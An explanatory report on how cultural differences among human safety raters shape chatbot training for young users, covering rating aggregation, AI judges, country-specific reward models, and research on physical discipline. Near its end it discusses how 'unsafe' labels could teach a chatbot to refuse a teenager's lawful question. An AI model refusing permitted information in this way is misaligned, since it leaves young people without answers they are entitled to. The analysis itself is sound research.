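Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of that difference could come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples. The unanimous set was also small, at about 15% of the responses. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain why averaging beat majority voting, because both produce about one score per response. A strong objection from one rater in three changes the average but not the majority vote.

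This is a good reason to keep split votes. But Ali and colleagues measured toxicity, so we don't know whether the outvoted raters would have preferred the resulting models.

The last stage of training can turn a modest preference into near certainty. Besides rewarding high scores, the procedure usually penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the version it started as. If β is the strength of that penalty and the two replies were equally likely at the start, the best possible result for the procedure has odds of

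e^(gap/β) to 1

in favour of the higher-scoring reply. With β at 1 and the pooled gap of 1.0, the chatbot gives the warm reply 73% of the time, which matches the raters' votes. With β at 0.1, the odds are more than 20,000 to 1. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but researchers have a name for the extreme case, "preference collapse".

Disagreement can also disappear before raters choose between responses, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). In its study of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading models did. Responses collected in the usual way were too alike for people with different values to choose differently. If both replies comfort the girl and suggest a school counsellor, a rater who wants the chatbot to mention the girl's aunt cannot express that preference by choosing either one.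 The researchers changed how they sampled responses, then collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries and released them as the Community Alignment dataset.

### Whether guidelines override the rater

The arithmetic so far assumes that raters vote according to their own sense of harm. If they follow a guideline instead, the guideline writer's culture may matter more than the raters' own.

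*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared raters trained in a safety policy with raters who had no such training. Both groups rated 1,000 pictures from an open challenge whose participants used innocent-looking prompts to get harmful pictures out of image generators. Five professional raters, whom the researchers call experts, had judged each picture under a safety policy. About 32 people from a pool of 630, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, also rated each one.

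For 25% of the pictures, most experts said "safe" while the diverse raters said "unsafe". They disagreed most about pictures that stereotyped a group of people. But the experts called some violent pictures unsafe that the diverse raters called safe.

Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the safety policy has gaps. If so, the experts passed the stereotypes because the policy did not cover them. But nobody recorded the experts' age, gender or ethnicity, so the experts might have disagreed with the diverse pool even without training.

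The 25% is also higher than a company should expect in ordinary work, because the researchers favoured pictures on which the experts had disagreed with one another or with the person who submitted the picture. Pictures that all five experts had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but only 5.5% of those in the study.

The difference was reversed in an earlier set of chatbot conversations, where experts were more likely than the crowd to say "unsafe". If the training caused both differences, a guideline can make raters either stricter or more lenient, depending on what it includes.

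#### What raters write in the comment box

Raters don't always keep to the task. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments from 637 raters on 1,000 pictures from the same challenge. The instructions told raters to focus on the picture, but some judged the prompt as well, and one said that the picture was harmless while the prompt "definitely" was not. Others treated a badly drawn face as harmful, although the instructions did not mention picture quality.

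A language model found moral language in about 24% of the comments and none in the instructions. The figure is rough because the model missed most of each kind of moral language when tested on posts that people had labelled. Comments about suffering or purity were associated with higher harm scores and slightly less agreement between raters. Davani and colleagues had linked the same two concerns to regional differences in ratings.

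Raters commented on only 17% of the pictures they judged, and a third of the raters never commented, so the comments may come disproportionately from people with strong reactions. The comments show that instructions leave room for personal judgement, but not how often that judgement changes a label. Wang and colleagues also conclude that guidelines influence which pictures raters flag. To measure that influence, researchers would have to give different guidelines to similar groups of raters.

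The wording of the question seems to matter. Rastogi and colleagues asked each rater how harmful they found a picture and how harmful other people would find it. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Group | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |

When the question was about other people, the gap between Black and white raters shrank from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men from 0.23 to 0.09. This may be because people differ more in their own reactions than in their picture of the general public. Raters for a youth-facing chatbot always judge harm to someone else, so they might differ less than people who report their own reactions, but they might differ more if each rater thinks of the children in their own country.

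### AI judges as substitutes for raters

Specialists can also write the rules and have AI judges apply them, as OpenAI's teen safety policies allow other developers to do. The judge then only has to interpret the rules correctly. Standing in for missing raters would be harder, because the judge would have to predict what people in a particular region would say.

Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on that task, using 7,119 items from DICES-990, D3 and CREHate. For each item, a model had to predict whether most raters in each cultural quadrant would call it unsafe. DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B learned from examples of the raters' verdicts, while Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano received only instructions.

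The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A perfect F1 is 1. A model that always says "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of items that really are unsafe. If 40% are unsafe, this thoughtless strategy scores 0.57.

The models beat that baseline on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. For the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant, no model did clearly better than always answering "unsafe". These two quadrants also have the fewest raters across the datasets, so they are where a company would most need a model to substitute for human raters.

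All four were small or lightweight models. DeBERTa-Large has 435 million parameters and Gemma-3-4B about 4 billion, so their failure is weak evidence of how the best AI judges available in late 2026 would perform.

Larger models have also been better at matching average opinion than at predicting differences between groups. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations that 112 people had also rated. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether white raters or raters from another ethnic group had found a conversation less safe, its answers had almost no relation to the groups' actual ratings.

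GPT-4 also passed 27 conversations that most of the raters had called unsafe. In 17 of them, someone had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given a harmless-sounding answer. The warm reply to the girl resembles these answers, so an AI judge could pass it when most people would not.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answer questions, including moral dilemmas and opinion surveys. A model scores 0 if it predicts no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, and 100 if its predictions are perfect. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

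Larger models scored higher, which suggests today's leading models would do better. But the models did poorly at imitating specific groups, especially religious and ideological ones. Tuning a model to follow instructions improved its predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them on questions that divided people. Greater size may not fix that last problem, and those divisive questions are the ones a company would want regional raters for.

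Preference training may remove some of the information an AI judge would need. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) examines the internal activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, as it processes responses that PRISM participants had chosen or rejected. Chosen and rejected responses had clearly different average activations in the base version of the model, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the version tuned to be a chatbot. The study suggests that a model trained towards one set of preferences cannot distinguish chosen from rejected responses under another set, and is therefore a poor judge of those preferences. One small model isn't enough to establish this for large ones.

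### Choosing which replies people should check

An AI judge that cannot predict how people in a region will rate a reply may still detect that the reply is likely to divide people. Saakyan and colleagues used the sensitivity score to select 485 culturally sensitive texts from D3, and added 485 that were labeled safe in every quadrant. They then trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to tell the two kinds apart.

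Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Both are only slightly above the 0.67 that a model would score by always answering "sensitive" when half the texts are sensitive. Gemma's improvement over that baseline was barely statistically significant, and DeBERTa's was not significant.

Even so, a weak filter could save work. About 11% of the texts in D3 were culturally sensitive, so a batch of 1,000 would contain about 109. If Gemma correctly classified 72% of the sensitive texts and 72% of the rest, it would flag about 330. This assumes that the rest resemble the texts that every quadrant had called safe. Human raters who read the flagged texts could find about 78 of the 109 sensitive ones, compared with about 36 if they read the same number at random.

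However, a company must first collect ratings from several regions to train the filter, and some texts in D3 probably count as sensitive only by chance. The filter would also miss about 30 of the 109 sensitive texts, which the company would then treat as safe.

### Models trained on different groups of raters

To test whether regional differences survive training, researchers can train copies of one model on ratings from different pools of raters and compare the copies. Ali and colleagues did this for gender, politics and ethnicity. They did not do it for German and American raters, whose ratings did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities measured.

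The choice of raters had a small but measurable effect on the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction that came from training on everybody's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 0.046.

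The last two results are surprising because conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. A likely reason is that training changes a model less when raters are satisfied with most of its responses. If the same happened with safety labels, training on lenient raters' labels would produce a more permissive chatbot, because those labels would discourage fewer replies.

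#### Reward models for seven countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of two general-purpose reward models for each of seven countries, using PRISM data from Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They then measured how often each copy gave the higher score to the response that people from its country had preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

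Training on a country's data raised the average accuracy of the smaller reward model, OpenAssistant, from 58.6% to 62.1%. The larger one, Tülu 3 8B, improved only from 62.6% to 62.9%, but even without the country data it was slightly more accurate than the smaller model was with it. The effect also varied by country. The smaller model improved by about nine points for Mexico but got about two points worse for South Africa.

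Some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM's conversations rather than from anything specific to the country. Testing the Chilean copy on Mexican preferences, and the Mexican copy on Chilean ones, would help separate these two effects.

Oh and colleagues also tried training only on the choices that went against the general model's scores, to teach each copy what was distinctive about its country's preferences. Average accuracy fell to 46.9% for the smaller model and 39.1% for the larger one, both worse than guessing. Most of a country's preferences are shared with other countries, and the copies had stopped predicting those.

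Their remedy is to give a choice less weight the more strongly the general model scored the other response higher. The weight is

min(e^((r_chosen − r_rejected)/β), 1),

where the scores come from the general model and β is a setting. In the earlier example, the pooled reward model puts the warm reply ahead of the refusal by 1.0. With β at 1, a region B rater who preferred the refusal would therefore count for only 0.37 of a vote.

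This method protects a model from careless or extreme ratings, and with some tuning it raised the smaller model's accuracy to 63.4%. But when nearly everyone in a region rejects a reply that the rest of the world likes, the method discounts their ratings, even though a safety team most needs to know about them in that case.

#### Chatbots for particular countries

Some researchers train a separate chatbot for each country. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international values survey. Language models turned each person's answers into dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that did not. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B on these invented preferences for Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They then gave each copy 900 other dilemmas and compared its answers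 with a separate study of national values.

Training moved every copy closer to its country's values. The average error fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Just telling the model where the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. In blind comparisons, people in India and Japan said the trained copy's answer was more typical of their country's values about 70% of the time. The result for Brazil, 58%, was not statistically significant. These comparisons used the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary conversation.

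The copies differed much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. This rose to 30% when the researchers replaced DPO with a simpler method that imitates the preferred responses. Agarwal and colleagues also trained copies on the Community Alignment dataset, which contains real people's choices. This improved the results moderately for India but not at all for Brazil.

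*Population Fidelity* (2026) reports less encouraging results from tuning models towards Germany and Mexico, then measuring how well their answers represented various populations. Tuning towards Germany improved 18 of 48 comparisons within Germany (37.5%) and 38.0% of those in other countries. Average scores fell slightly both within Germany and elsewhere. Tuning towards Mexico likewise improved only 18 of 48 comparisons within Mexico. A company could therefore train a chatbot this way and label it "German" even though it represents Germans no better than before.

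Other researchers are trying to improve the method. *PALMs* (2026), for example, trains one model per country to write out a reason before predicting which response people there would prefer.

Comparisons of chatbots trained on different pools of raters also have to account for style. In *PRISM-X* (2026), training on people's preferences made a model's first responses 71 characters longer on average, and people tended to prefer longer responses. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. If one country's raters like long answers, a chatbot trained on their choices may seem more caring than another mainly because its answers are longer.

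None of these experiments trained models on ratings of replies to minors. KIDLlama learned from replies to children, but an AI judge chose those replies, and the researchers did not train separate versions on ratings from different countries. The results for adults suggest that a chatbot trained on Bangladeshi labels and one trained on American labels would answer the girl somewhat differently, though their answers would probably differ less than the raters' judgments did. This may not hold for children, because companies give their chatbots extra rules for young users. If both chatbots had to follow the same strict rule about family conflict, the girl might get the same reply from each.

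## By what standard a rater's judgement is wrong

If a chatbot trained on Bangladeshi labels and one trained on American labels gave the 14-year-old different replies, someone would still have to decide which was better for her. The disagreement alone doesn't show that either group of raters made a mistake. A label can only be wrong by some standard, and four are plausible: what most local adults think, what evidence shows about injury to children, what rights children have under international law, and what the young person says.

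### The case for each standard

Local adults usually know what an act means where they live, and the meaning can affect how much it hurts. *Physical Discipline and Children's Adjustment* (Lansford, Chang and colleagues, 2005) mentions a mother who made small cuts on her two sons' cheeks. A judge dismissed the case against her after hearing that the cuts initiated the boys into her ancestors' tribe. The researchers think parents within a culture usually strike a reasonable balance between short-term harm and long-term good, but that protecting children from serious, lasting harm sometimes requires a global standard.

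The local majority can be hard to identify, or may not exist. In *Latent profiles of parental discipline in Singapore*, 28.5% of parents wanted to ban physical punishment at home, 46.7% did not, and 20.7% did not know. Local people can also misjudge one another. In *The changing landscape of discipline in Egypt*, parents' average score for physical discipline was 17.0 for their community's use and 10.2 for their own. Some parents may have understated their own use, but a rater who reports what "people here" accept could also be overestimating how harsh her society is.

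A reply that leaves children worse off is a bad reply, even if every adult in the country approves of it. However, there is little evidence about whether chatbots injure children. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports on a workshop where 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, repeatedly said that companies and policymakers lack robust evidence on how AI affects children's development and relationships.

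One advantage of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) is that every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. A company that applies it in Nigeria or Pakistan is therefore using a standard that the country's government has accepted, and not only Californian opinion. The convention also leaves room for local custom. Article 5 requires states to respect the guidance that parents give a child and, where local custom provides for it, the guidance of the extended family or community. This guidance has to suit the child's "evolving capacities", so parents should direct a 14-year-old less than a 6-year-old.

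Article 16 in Humanium's excerpts from the *Convention on the Rights of the Child* protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence. A father who goes through his daughter's phone might be guiding her under Article 5 or violating Article 16, depending on his reasons and her age. Raters who knew both articles could still disagree about him.

The young person's own account matters because the reply is meant to help her, and she may be the only one who knows whether it made her feel ashamed. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard. In their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), UNICEF, the Convention's monitoring committee and other bodies call for a diverse group of children to take part at every stage of designing and reviewing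 AI models. But some harms only become apparent years later, so her account at the time may miss them.

### Physical discipline in six countries

Physical discipline is a useful test of whether local approval makes an act harmless, because societies differ in how far they accept it and researchers have measured how the children fare. Lansford and colleagues interviewed 336 mother-child pairs in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. The children were aged 6 to 17, averaging about ten and a half, and most of the families were middle class by local standards.

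Each mother rated how often she spanked or slapped, grabbed or shook, and beat up her child, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost every day). Mothers and children also estimated how often other parents did these things, which gave the researchers two measures of how normal the practices seemed. The mothers completed a checklist about their children's aggression and anxiety, and everywhere except Italy, the children completed a similar one about themselves.

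The researchers expected physical discipline to go with problems mainly where it was unusual. A child who thinks that all parents hit their children may take a slap as ordinary discipline, while one who thinks it is rare may take it as rejection. In simplified form, their model was

score = a + b × use + c × norm + d × (use × norm).

"Use" is how often the mother uses physical discipline, and "norm" is how common the mother or child believes it is, both measured relative to the average for all the families. The link between use and problems is b + d × norm, so a negative d means the link weakens as the practice seems more common. In three of the eight tests, d was negative and statistically significant. For those three tests, the table shows how many points the problem score rose for each one-point rise in use.

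| Problem | Who estimated the norm | Norm at its average | Norm one point above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, reported by the mother | Mother | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Anxiety, reported by the mother | Child | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Aggression, reported by the child | Child | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The link between physical discipline and anxiety was about half as strong when mothers estimated the norm at one point above average, and more than a third weaker when children did. On these figures, the link would disappear only if mothers believed other parents used physical discipline about once a week, or if children believed parents used it almost every day. The average estimate was below once a month in every country.

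The link between being hit by their mothers and children's own reports of aggression almost vanished among children who thought physical discipline was common. But those children reported more aggression than others, whether their mothers hit them often or rarely. Perhaps children who see a lot of hitting learn to be aggressive even if nobody hits them. So the weaker link doesn't show that hitting does no damage where it is normal.

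Lansford and colleagues also compared countries by how often mothers used physical discipline. They report that physical discipline was associated with more aggression and anxiety in all six countries, and most strongly where it was rarest. Each one-point rise in physical discipline was associated with about 6 more points of aggression (calculated from the published figures) in Thailand, where mothers used it least, but with almost no increase in Kenya, where they used it most. The study is therefore weak evidence that physical discipline makes children more aggressive in Kenya. With only six countries, differences in income or religion could also explain the pattern.

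The mothers reported both their own conduct and most of the problems in these results, and a difficult child may provoke more punishment. The study therefore can't show that the punishment caused the problems.

### Larger studies since then

*Interactions of gender inequality and parental discipline predicting child aggression* (Ward, Grogan-Kaylor and colleagues, 2024) used data from 208,156 households with children aged three or four in 63 low- and middle-income countries. Parents' discipline was less strongly linked to children's aggression in countries with more gender inequality, but children there were more aggressive overall. This resembles what the older children reported about themselves in the six-country study.

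It is not a direct replication, because gender inequality is different from acceptance of hitting. The survey also asked how adults had disciplined one randomly chosen child in the household, who might have been a sibling of the child whose aggression it recorded.

A meta-analysis of 189 studies in 92 low- and middle-income countries gives clearer evidence on whether the harm holds across regions. According to *Physical punishment of children* (2026) in the BMJ, it found that physical punishment was associated with the same bad outcomes in every region as in rich countries, including mental health problems, poor school results and more behaviour problems. NYU Steinhardt's *Spanking and other physical discipline lead to exclusively negative outcomes* summarises the same analysis and adds that 65 countries have fully or partly banned the practice. A regional average can still hide communities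 where the effect is small.

Lansford and colleagues review earlier American research, some of which found that physical discipline was associated with more behaviour problems among white children but not among Black children. *Physical discipline as a normative childhood experience in Singapore* describes a minority view that physical discipline can be useful when milder methods fail, but notes that the great majority of studies point to harm even from spanking. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to be hit, so they have to infer causes from other evidence. Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues (2018), in *The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children*, discuss how far hundreds of studies support a causal conclusion.

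The evidence as a whole suggests that a local norm can change the size of a harm without eliminating it. A Kenyan rater who says that foreigners overestimate how much an occasional slap upsets a Kenyan boy may be right. But if she also approves a chatbot reply telling him that being hit does children no harm, the evidence is against that judgement.

### A teenager who asks in confidence

UNICEF (2026) estimates that at least 20 million children in 10 countries have used AI and that more than 2 million, or one in ten, ask it for advice about things that worry them. The estimates are based on surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, reported by UNICEF Innocenti (2026), the agency's research office.

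A hypothetical 15-year-old boy lives in a country where most families disapprove of homosexuality. He asks a chatbot whether something is wrong with him because he likes boys, and begs it not to tell anyone. The chatbot replies that many people feel this way, that it is not an illness, and that he doesn't have to tell anybody. It also warns him that anyone who uses his phone could read the conversation.

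Most local adults would probably call this reply unsafe. They might want the chatbot to refuse to discuss the subject, or to send the boy to his parents. But sending him to them could be dangerous. Lansford and colleagues cite research across several cultures in which children's perception of rejection by their parents was the strongest correlate of poor adjustment. This is a reason not to push the boy into a conversation that may end in rejection, although the research was not about replies like this one.

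The Convention mostly supports the reply, but an objecting government could also cite parts of it. It gives children the right to seek information and the right to privacy. However, Article 13 allows states to restrict the right to information by law where necessary to protect public morals, and parents have a right to guide their children. The ITU statement says that restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and must not keep children from "age-appropriate information". The boy's government could answer that information about homosexuality isn't appropriate at 15.

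The same statement asks for parents' informed consent before an AI system processes a child's personal data. This protects children from companies, but a boy who needs his father's permission to use a chatbot may find it harder to ask this question in private.

The boy himself wanted an answer and secrecy. He would probably be glad of the reply, but he may not have realised who else could read it.

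If the company defers to the local verdict, the boy gets no answer or goes to people who may reject him. But local raters may see dangers that foreigners miss. A rater in Amsterdam might prefer a reply that also suggests a school counsellor. A rater from the boy's country might know that the counsellor would call his parents, or that he shares an account with his brothers, as some children in the Saudi fieldwork did. The company should listen to that rater about the counsellor and the account, even if it overrules her on whether the boy should get an answer.

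### A child who discloses harm by a parent

Suppose a 10-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her father beats her with a belt when she gets poor marks. The chatbot says this is not her fault and asks whether she is hurt. It encourages her to tell a trusted adult outside the home and gives her the number of a children's helpline.

The Convention is much clearer about this case. Article 19 requires states to protect children from violence by their parents, and *Physical punishment of children* treats physical punishment as a violation of children's rights. Article 5 respects local custom in how a child is guided in using her rights, but that guidance can hardly include beating her. The ITU statement also calls for states to give children confidential ways to report AI-related harm, though the girl needs a service that deals with harm at home.

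Evidence about injury also supports taking her seriously. WHO's *Corporal punishment of children* reports that in 58 countries with data on severity, about 17% of the children who received corporal punishment had suffered severe forms in the past month, such as blows to the head or hard, repeated hitting. But evidence that beatings harm children doesn't show that calling a helpline will make this girl safer, because that depends on who answers and what they do next.

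The girl might say that she deserved it and only wants help with her maths. A child can consider a beating normal and still be worse off for it, so her calm is no reason to drop the subject. She may well know better than any rater which adult will believe her and what her father will do if he finds out.

Where many parents hit their children with a belt, local raters might think the chatbot is overreacting. If they preferred a reply that told the girl to study harder and respect her father, deferring to them would teach the chatbot to leave children in danger.

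Yet a foreign rater who insists on "call the police" could put her in danger too, if the local police would bring her home and tell her father what she said. Local raters might know this, and also that a grandmother or a teacher could take her in. In both cases, local raters are most useful for predicting what will happen after the reply, and their approval of what the parents do should carry much less weight.

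### What UNICEF recommends

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* draws on the Convention to set ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, non-discrimination, support for children's best interests, and inclusion of children. The third version, published in 2025, has more on AI companions. UNICEF consulted experts and used a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries to write it.

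UNICEF has since addressed chatbots specifically in *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), published in June, which compares how six jurisdictions regulate them and makes recommendations for businesses. UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026) reports that Henrietta Ridley, who leads the agency's AI work, told a UN event in September that children's experience of AI varies with age, language, culture and circumstances. The article concludes that any evaluation must account for these differences. On 1 December, UNICEF's head, Catherine Russell, called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026).

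The ten requirements include no rule for choosing between a local rater's verdict and a foreign rater's. Companies would like more help with this. At the July workshop, participants repeatedly asked what counts as harmful content for children, and how a company can apply one global approach without conflicting with local norms or freedom of expression. They pointed out that children's privacy and safety have no globally recognised baseline, and they were interested in minimum standards.

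### Three remedies

A stratified rater pool, which has a fixed number of raters from each country or social group, would make it more likely that somebody notices the problem with the school counsellor. But it only changes who votes, and if the company added raters from places where most people accept beatings, more of the pool might reject the reply that gives the girl a helpline number. A company should therefore report each group's votes separately and ask raters for their reasons, so that "her father will find out" doesn't count the same as "a daughter should not complain".

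A common minimum, with country rules like KIDBench's added to it, would handle the two hard cases better. The minimum would apply everywhere, and raters would not vote on it. It might forbid a chatbot from telling a child that a beating is harmless, or from sending a child back to the person hurting them without suggesting anyone else. Each country could add its own rules on matters such as whom to suggest as a trusted adult or how to discuss religion.

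A minimum made up only of prohibitions would not be enough, because a country could keep adding prohibitions until the chatbot refused to tell the boy anything, and still comply. The minimum also has to require the chatbot to answer a health question truthfully at a level the child can understand, for example, and to offer some route to help when a child is in danger. Participants in UNICEF's workshop made a related complaint that company and government policies often focus on safety and neglect rights such as access to information.

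Local child-safety experts could write the country rules and check whether the helplines work. They may also be less accepting of local practice than the public is. In a survey cited by Lansford and colleagues, 97% of doctors and nurses at eight hospitals in eastern China thought Chinese parents widely used physical discipline, and 76% personally disapproved of it. Such people would know the facts of the girl's situation but would not necessarily excuse her father. However, the disagreements among psychiatrists and practitioners described earlier make it risky to rely on one expert per country. An expert who works for the state may also be unable to approve the reply to the boy.

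### Objections to the remedies

One objection is that country rules stereotype people. A chatbot that assumes every Singaporean family accepts physical punishment would be wrong about the parents there who want it banned at home. Lansford and colleagues caution that attitudes differ within Thailand, which has recent child protection laws and a saying that parents who love their children should beat them. A company can reduce the problem by limiting country rules mostly to facts, such as laws and a helpline's opening hours, and by having the chatbot ask the child about her own family. Some of the problem would remain, because someone still has to choose which facts to include.

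Collecting labels from many countries is also expensive. Ten raters in each of 20 countries would produce 200,000 labels for 1,000 replies, which would take about 6,700 hours at two minutes a label. The businesses at UNICEF's workshop also said that testing slows product launches and may expose a company to legal trouble, so some participants suggested a certificate to reward companies that do it. A company could save money by having AI judges select the replies that people need to check, although such filters have weaknesses. It could also start with the conversations in which a wrong answer does the most damage, putting disclosures of abuse well ahead of homework questions.

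The most serious objection is that governments could use "local norms" to restrict what young people may read. If a company accepts that harm depends partly on culture, an official can tell it that information about homosexuality harms the country's children and demand that its raters label such information unsafe. Under human rights law, a government's claim about local values does not prove that a restriction is necessary or proportionate. That is a good reply, but it may not help a company that will lose access to the market if it refuses.

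Such a company can at least keep the law separate from the safety label. If it has to block an answer in one country, it can record a legal restriction there and leave the answer labelled safe. If it tells raters to mark the answer "unsafe" instead, that label is mixed with the others in the training data, and a chatbot may learn to refuse the same question from a 15-year-old in a country where the answer is legal.
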